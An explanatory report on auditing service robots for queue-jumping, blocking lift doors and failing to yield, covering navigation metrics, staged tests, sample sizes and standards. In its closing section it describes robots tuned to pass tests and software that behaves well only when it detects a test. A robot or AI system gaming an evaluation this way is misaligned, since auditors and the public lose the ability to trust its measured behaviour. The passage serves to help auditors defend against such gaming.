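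*Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) proposes six social measures: how long the robot is too close to someone, how long its path ahead overlaps a person's, how much time everyone needs to reach their destinations, how jerkily the robot moves, how long it exceeds walking speed, and how consistently it keeps to one side. The test has seven scenarios. In four, the robot goes through a small crowd that is crossing a circle, moving at random, walking parallel to the robot or walking across its path. In the other three, the robot meets, overtakes or crosses the path of one person.

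None of the seven scenarios includes people queuing or taking a lift. Wang and colleagues mention the norm of letting people leave a lift before others enter, but exclude it because such norms depend heavily on context. That is reasonable for a general test of crowd navigation, but a robot could do well on it without being tested in a queue or lift.

The results also show that an efficient robot can be inconsiderate. Of four navigation programs tested in simulation, RGL was the fastest and gave the lowest combined travel time for everyone, but it spent about three and a half times as long in people's personal space as the most cautious program.

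### How a robot can cut in and still score well

Suppose three customers are waiting at a counter, one metre apart, when a robot arrives. Each customer takes 60 seconds to serve and the robot takes 30. The robot can join the queue a metre behind the last customer, or go to the side of the counter, 1.3 metres from the nearest person, where the staff serve it first.

| Measure | Joins the queue | Cuts in from the side |
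|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Time until the robot is finished | 210 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Combined time for robot and customers | 570 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Smallest distance to a person | 1 metre | 1.3 metres |
| Share of time within 1.2 metres of a person | 86% | 0% |
| Customers overtaken | 0 | 3 |

Cutting in does at least as well on every measure except the last. The combined time falls, even though each of the three people waits 30 seconds longer, because serving the quickest customer first always shortens the total. Cutting in also keeps the robot further from people, because queuing properly means standing close to a stranger.

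Wang and colleagues suggest a general personal-space limit of 1.2 metres, although they used 20 centimetres in their own tests to match the programs. They argue that this measure also covers cutting through a group, because people in a group stand too close together for a robot to pass between them without coming near them. The measure detects a robot that drives through the gap between two customers, but not one that goes round them.

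Questionnaires can pick up some of what these measures miss. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 numerical measures with ratings by 70 people, who watched animations of 24 encounters and scored the robot on qualities such as friendliness and smoothness. It concludes that current measures capture some aspects of a robot's behaviour but leave out important subjective ones. None of the eight scenarios involved a queue, and the animations showed the scenes from above, which makes distance easy to judge but a customer's annoyance hard to see.

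*Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022) proposes asking people a single question, with a five-point scale for how far they accept the robot's behaviour. Passengers in a hurry might answer one question, but the answer won't show what went wrong. Someone at the back of a queue may also have missed the robot pushing in at the front.

Roesler, Bagheri and Aly (2023), in *Toward Understanding the Effects of Socially Aware Robot Behavior*, surveyed researchers about the characteristics and metrics that would make a good general benchmark of norm compliance. Earlier experiments had looked at norm-following only in specific scenarios. The paper also reports a discussion of whether robots should follow human norms or have their own. The answer affects scoring because, if judged by human norms, a robot that always waits at a marked spot by the lift would lose points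 for not standing where a polite person would, even if everyone in the building liked the arrangement. It would be fairer to score a robot against rules that its operator has published.

### Measures that would catch queue-jumping

An encounter here means one occasion when a robot and at least one person want the same lift, doorway or place at a counter. Let *a* be the time someone arrives and *b* the time they board or get served, with *r* standing for the robot. The number of places the robot gains out of order is then

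G = the number of people i for whom aᵢ < aᵣ and bᵢ > bᵣ

The count should leave out anyone who waved the robot ahead or was only waiting for a friend. If the lift had room for everybody, the count should also leave out people who boarded it just after the robot, because they lost nothing.

The delay to those people is

D = Σ (bᵢ − bᵢ*)

where *b*ᵢ* is when person *i* would have gone if the robot had kept its place. Suppose a lift comes every two minutes and can take either the robot or three people. Four people are waiting when the robot arrives and takes the lift. Three of them go two minutes later than they should have, and so does the fourth, who has to take the lift after that. The robot has gained four places and caused eight minutes of delay.

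A robot can also delay people without overtaking anyone. At the hotel lift in Okinawa, the doors stayed open for an average of 42.5 seconds while the robot boarded. If they would otherwise have closed after 12.5 seconds, five passengers would each have lost 30 seconds, or two and a half minutes in total.

| Measure | How to compute it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Places gained out of order | Count earlier arrivals who went later | Arrival and boarding times from a fixed camera |
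| Delay to people | Compare their boarding times with those in the correct order | The same times, plus the lift's log |
| Doors blocked | Add up the seconds the robot is in the doorway while someone is trying to get through | Robot's position log, door sensor and video |
| Yields completed | Divide the times a person got through without having to stop or swerve by the times the robot should have given way | Video |

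The last measure matters because a robot can try to give way and fail. In the airport hall, the cleaning robot stopped for a mother and child, then drove into the path they chose. Its log would probably show a correct stop for pedestrians, but an observer would record a failed attempt to give way.

Some researchers already measure delay in a similar way. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes an evaluation of a robot that cleans a pedestrian underpass, including how long people and the robot take to resolve a conflict and how long passers-by take to cross compared with a baseline. The same method would work in a lift lobby if someone recorded waiting times for a week or two before the robot arrived. The comparison would be misleading if the office was half empty during that period, so the assessor should match the days and hours.

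*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* also includes age, gender and language skills as factors, to find out whether a robot works less well for some people. Each of the four measures in the table needs a similar breakdown, particularly for priority passengers. A robot that completes 98% of its required yields overall might complete only half of those required for people with canes.

### Whose cameras, and whose privacy?

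The robot's own records are the easiest evidence to collect, but they omit people it failed to detect. If its software misses a child, the robot is more likely to push in front of that child, and its log won't show that it did. The log will therefore undercount queue-jumping most for the people the robot detects least reliably. An auditor needs at least a sample of evidence from a separate source, such as a camera above the lift or a human observer.

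A camera above the lift records everybody who passes, including people who have never interacted with the robot. Software could turn the video into times and positions and delete the footage the same day, except for a few random clips that an auditor can use to check the software's output. A depth sensor is less intrusive because it records shapes rather than faces. But even a list of times can identify someone if it shows that a wheelchair user reached the only lift on the fourth floor at 9:40 every morning.

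The breakdown by group is the most sensitive part, because labelling passers-by as disabled means guessing at their health. Observers in Amsterdam filled in forms instead of filming, which protects people's privacy better but makes it impossible to recheck a disputed encounter. An operator can avoid most of the problem by using staged tests for the breakdown, with volunteers who can say what they need and agree to be recorded. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* asks researchers to respect participants' privacy, time and informed consent, and consent is much easier to get from volunteers than from a boarding crowd.

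### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose an auditor watches a robot for 300 encounters and sees no violations. The robot may still break the rules now and then. If its true violation rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

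(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Encounters without a violation | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a robot completes 300 encounters without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 1%, which would satisfy most building managers. But if only three of those encounters involved a wheelchair user, the limit for wheelchair users is 63%. A robot that pushed in front of wheelchair users one time in five would complete three encounters without a violation about half the time.

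Fixing this through more observation would be slow. If one encounter in a hundred involves a wheelchair user, an auditor would have to watch about 5,900 encounters to see 59 with wheelchair users and bring the limit for that group down to 5%. The auditor could stage 59 such encounters in about five hours, at five minutes each. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* recommends staged interactions partly because some encounters are too rare to wait for. Auditors therefore need staged tests to find out how a robot treats priority passengers.

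The volunteers need to vary. Fifty-nine runs with one person in one wheelchair are not independent, because software that detects that wheelchair once will probably detect it every time. Ten people with different wheelchairs, clothes and ways of moving would be more informative. The same applies to canes, walkers, guide dogs and prams.

Comparing a robot's failure rates between groups takes far more data than checking one group against a fixed limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot fails 10% of cane users but 5% of other people, an auditor would need roughly 430 encounters with each group. Few operators would pay for that many. Operators could instead set the same maximum violation rate for every group and check each group against that limit.

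Requiring zero violations can be too strict. A robot with a true violation rate of 1% would complete 59 runs without a violation only 55% of the time. If the auditor allows one violation in 93 runs, the limit on the violation rate is still 5%, but the same robot would pass 76% of the time. Allowing one violation makes sense for a minor fault such as standing too far back, but not for trapping someone in a lift.

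### What standards and laws require

Technical standards are mostly voluntary, though contracts and laws can refer to them. In 2014, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, on the safety of personal care robots, and it has since drafted a broader edition for service robots. It is also working on ISO 4448, a series about robots in public areas. The first part, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, came out in August 2024 as a technical report, which gives an overview and sets no requirements.

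| Rule | Status | Queue order, yielding or priority |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, broader edition drafted | Covers injury and other hazards, not whose turn it is |
| ISO 4448, Part 1 | Published in 2024 as an overview | Discusses behaviour on pedestrian routes without setting rules |
| ISO 4448, Parts 5 and 7 | Proposals received in May 2024 | Could set rules for access and behaviour on pedestrian routes |
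| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covers safety and stress, not whose turn it is |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, applying in stages | No rule on order or yielding |
| Local laws and permits | Vary from place to place | Often require yielding to pedestrians, but don't deal with queues |

ISO 4448 is the most likely place for an international rule on giving way. The contents list of the ISO (2024) report has headings for how robots behave on human pathways and how they signal to people. On 2 May 2024, ISO received a proposal for a separate part on behaviour. A proposal is the earliest stage, so a finished standard could be years away. According to ISO, a working group has already prepared a draft of Part 3, on anticipating risks at middle distance.

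The series may not adopt the rule that robots always give way. Its project lead, Bern Grush, called this rule inadequate in a World Economic Forum article. He also asked whether two robots should settle who goes first by order of arrival or by the importance of their cargo. If a standard allows some robots to claim priority, it will need a way to check those claims. According to a summary of the ISO report, the first part of the series mentions a journey data recorder. If such a recorder stored each priority claim with the loading record, an inspector could compare the two.

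The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress that machines may cause people who share a space with them. It doesn't mention turns, though one could argue that a robot that keeps pushing in causes such stress. It also requires certain machines that adapt their own behaviour to communicate what they are about to do, and why, to their operators, but this doesn't cover the people at the lift doors, who have more need to know. Some machines must keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. These would help after an injury, but they needn't include a robot's decision to board ahead of somebody.

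The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI that performs a safety function in certain machinery as high-risk. The duties for such products were due to begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A robot that systematically obstructed disabled passengers might commit such a breach, but one that jumped an ordinary lunch queue would not.

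Local laws come closest to a rule about who goes first. Florida, for example, requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians on pavements and crossings, and not to interfere with them unreasonably. This doesn't cover what happens inside a building when the robot reached the lift first. The owner of an airport, station or office can already address this by contract, because it decides which robots may work on its premises. The contract can require queue rules, test results and access to records.

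### What an audit could consist of

An audit should start with the operator's published rules, because without them the auditor has nothing to check the robot against. The auditor can then stage test scenes before the robot goes into service. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible method, in which a fixed set of scenarios is followed by on-the-spot questionnaires. Its experiments suggest that other teams can repeat the protocol in different buildings.

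The next table shows some scenes for queues and lifts. It assumes that the operator's rules are to let people out, keep to the order of arrival and give priority passengers the lift.

| Staged scene | The robot passes if |
|---|---|
| It arrives at a counter where four people are waiting | It joins behind the fourth and is served fifth |
| Two people are leaving the lift, one of them slowly on crutches | It stays clear of the doorway until both are out |
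| A passenger decides to get out when the robot is already in the doorway | It clears the doorway within five seconds |
| A wheelchair user arrives after it, and the lift has room for only one of them | It lets them board and leaves them space to turn |
| The next lift is 150 seconds away and people are waiting | It behaves as it does when the next lift is 30 seconds away |

The last scene is included because a robot trained with a fixed penalty for cutting in may behave well until the lifts slow down. An auditor can slow the lifts by taking one out of service for an hour. Running all five scenes 59 times each, at five minutes a run, would take about 25 hours.

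The robot's developers should not play the people in the test scenes. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* relays reports of robots that rarely hit anyone on the development team but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. Developers in a test queue might similarly leave a gap of the size their software handles well.

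Once the robot is in service, the auditor should watch it at the busiest times as well as the quiet ones. Two observers should separately score some of the same encounters, because they may disagree, as Naver's two experts often did about where a robot should wait. If they can't agree whether a robot pushed in, the rule is probably too vague and the operator should rewrite it.

The auditor should interview a few people as well as observe, because people who step aside early may still be dissatisfied, as in Amsterdam. The auditor should also speak to people who took the stairs when they saw the robot.

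### Incidents and complaints

Some failures are too rare for any test to find, so operators need to report them when they happen, rather than rely on the people affected to post about them online. These reports should cover injuries, falls, people trapped in or kept out of a lift, blocked exits and ramps, and false claims of urgency. Less serious violations could go into a monthly total, published with the number of trips, since ten violations in 500 trips are much worse than ten in 50,000.

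Bystanders can only complain if they know whom to contact. The robot should carry a number readable from a few metres away, and a sign by the lift should give a telephone number as well as a web link. A small code printed on a knee-high robot is of little use to someone who is blind or can't bend down. When a complaint arrives, the operator should keep the records from a few minutes before and after the event, which it might otherwise delete under its normal rules.

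Complaints are better for discovering problems than for comparing operators. An operator that makes complaining easy will receive more complaints, and should not be rated worse for that than one whose contact details are hard to find. People who pass a robot every day may also stop reporting a fault that still delays them.

### Who should run the audit?

The manufacturer knows the robot best and can test it before anyone buys it, but has a financial interest in selling it. The building's operator knows the lifts and the busy hours, but may be earning money from the deliveries. It would be sensible for an independent laboratory to run the staged scenes once for each model, and for the operator to pay an outside observer to do a shorter check on site. Serious incidents would be reported to a public authority, which could identify problems that recur across cities, such as the same model blocking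 ramps in three of them.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that disability advocates, urban planners, ethicists and affected communities help design and evaluate early trials. Disabled people are especially useful at the design stage because they can point out situations that an engineer would leave out, such as a robot that stops to give way on the only piece of floor where a wheelchair can turn. They should be paid for this work, like the other experts.

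The most obvious objection to testing is its cost. A company that sells thousands of robots can afford twenty-five hours of staged tests with several volunteers and a hired lobby, but a café with one robot can't. If all buyers of a model shared its laboratory results, the café would only need a short check at its own counter. The checks should also match the risk, so a robot that mops an empty station at night needs much less scrutiny than one that shares a hospital lift with patients.

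Another objection is that tests may enforce outdated norms. People may also come to accept behaviour that annoyed them when they first met a robot. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing robots against the operator's current rules and asking people once a year whether those rules still suit them. Some requirements, such as keeping ramps and doorways clear, should stay fixed no matter how used to the robots people get.

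Manufacturers may also tune their robots to the test. A navigation program trained only on random crowds succeeded 86.1% of the time in Wang and colleagues' scenarios, and 93.5% of the time after they retrained it on four of those scenarios. The wider training was useful in itself, but the result also shows that practising a test can raise the score. The worst case is software that behaves well only when it detects a test, like the software Volkswagen used to pass emissions tests on its diesel cars.

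An auditor can make it harder to tune a robot to the test by publishing the rules but not the exact scenes, and by changing the number of people, their positions and the lift's timing between runs. Unannounced visits would help show whether the robot behaves the same way in ordinary service. The auditor also needs to know about software updates and to repeat part of the test after a major one, because the robot may no longer be running the program that passed.
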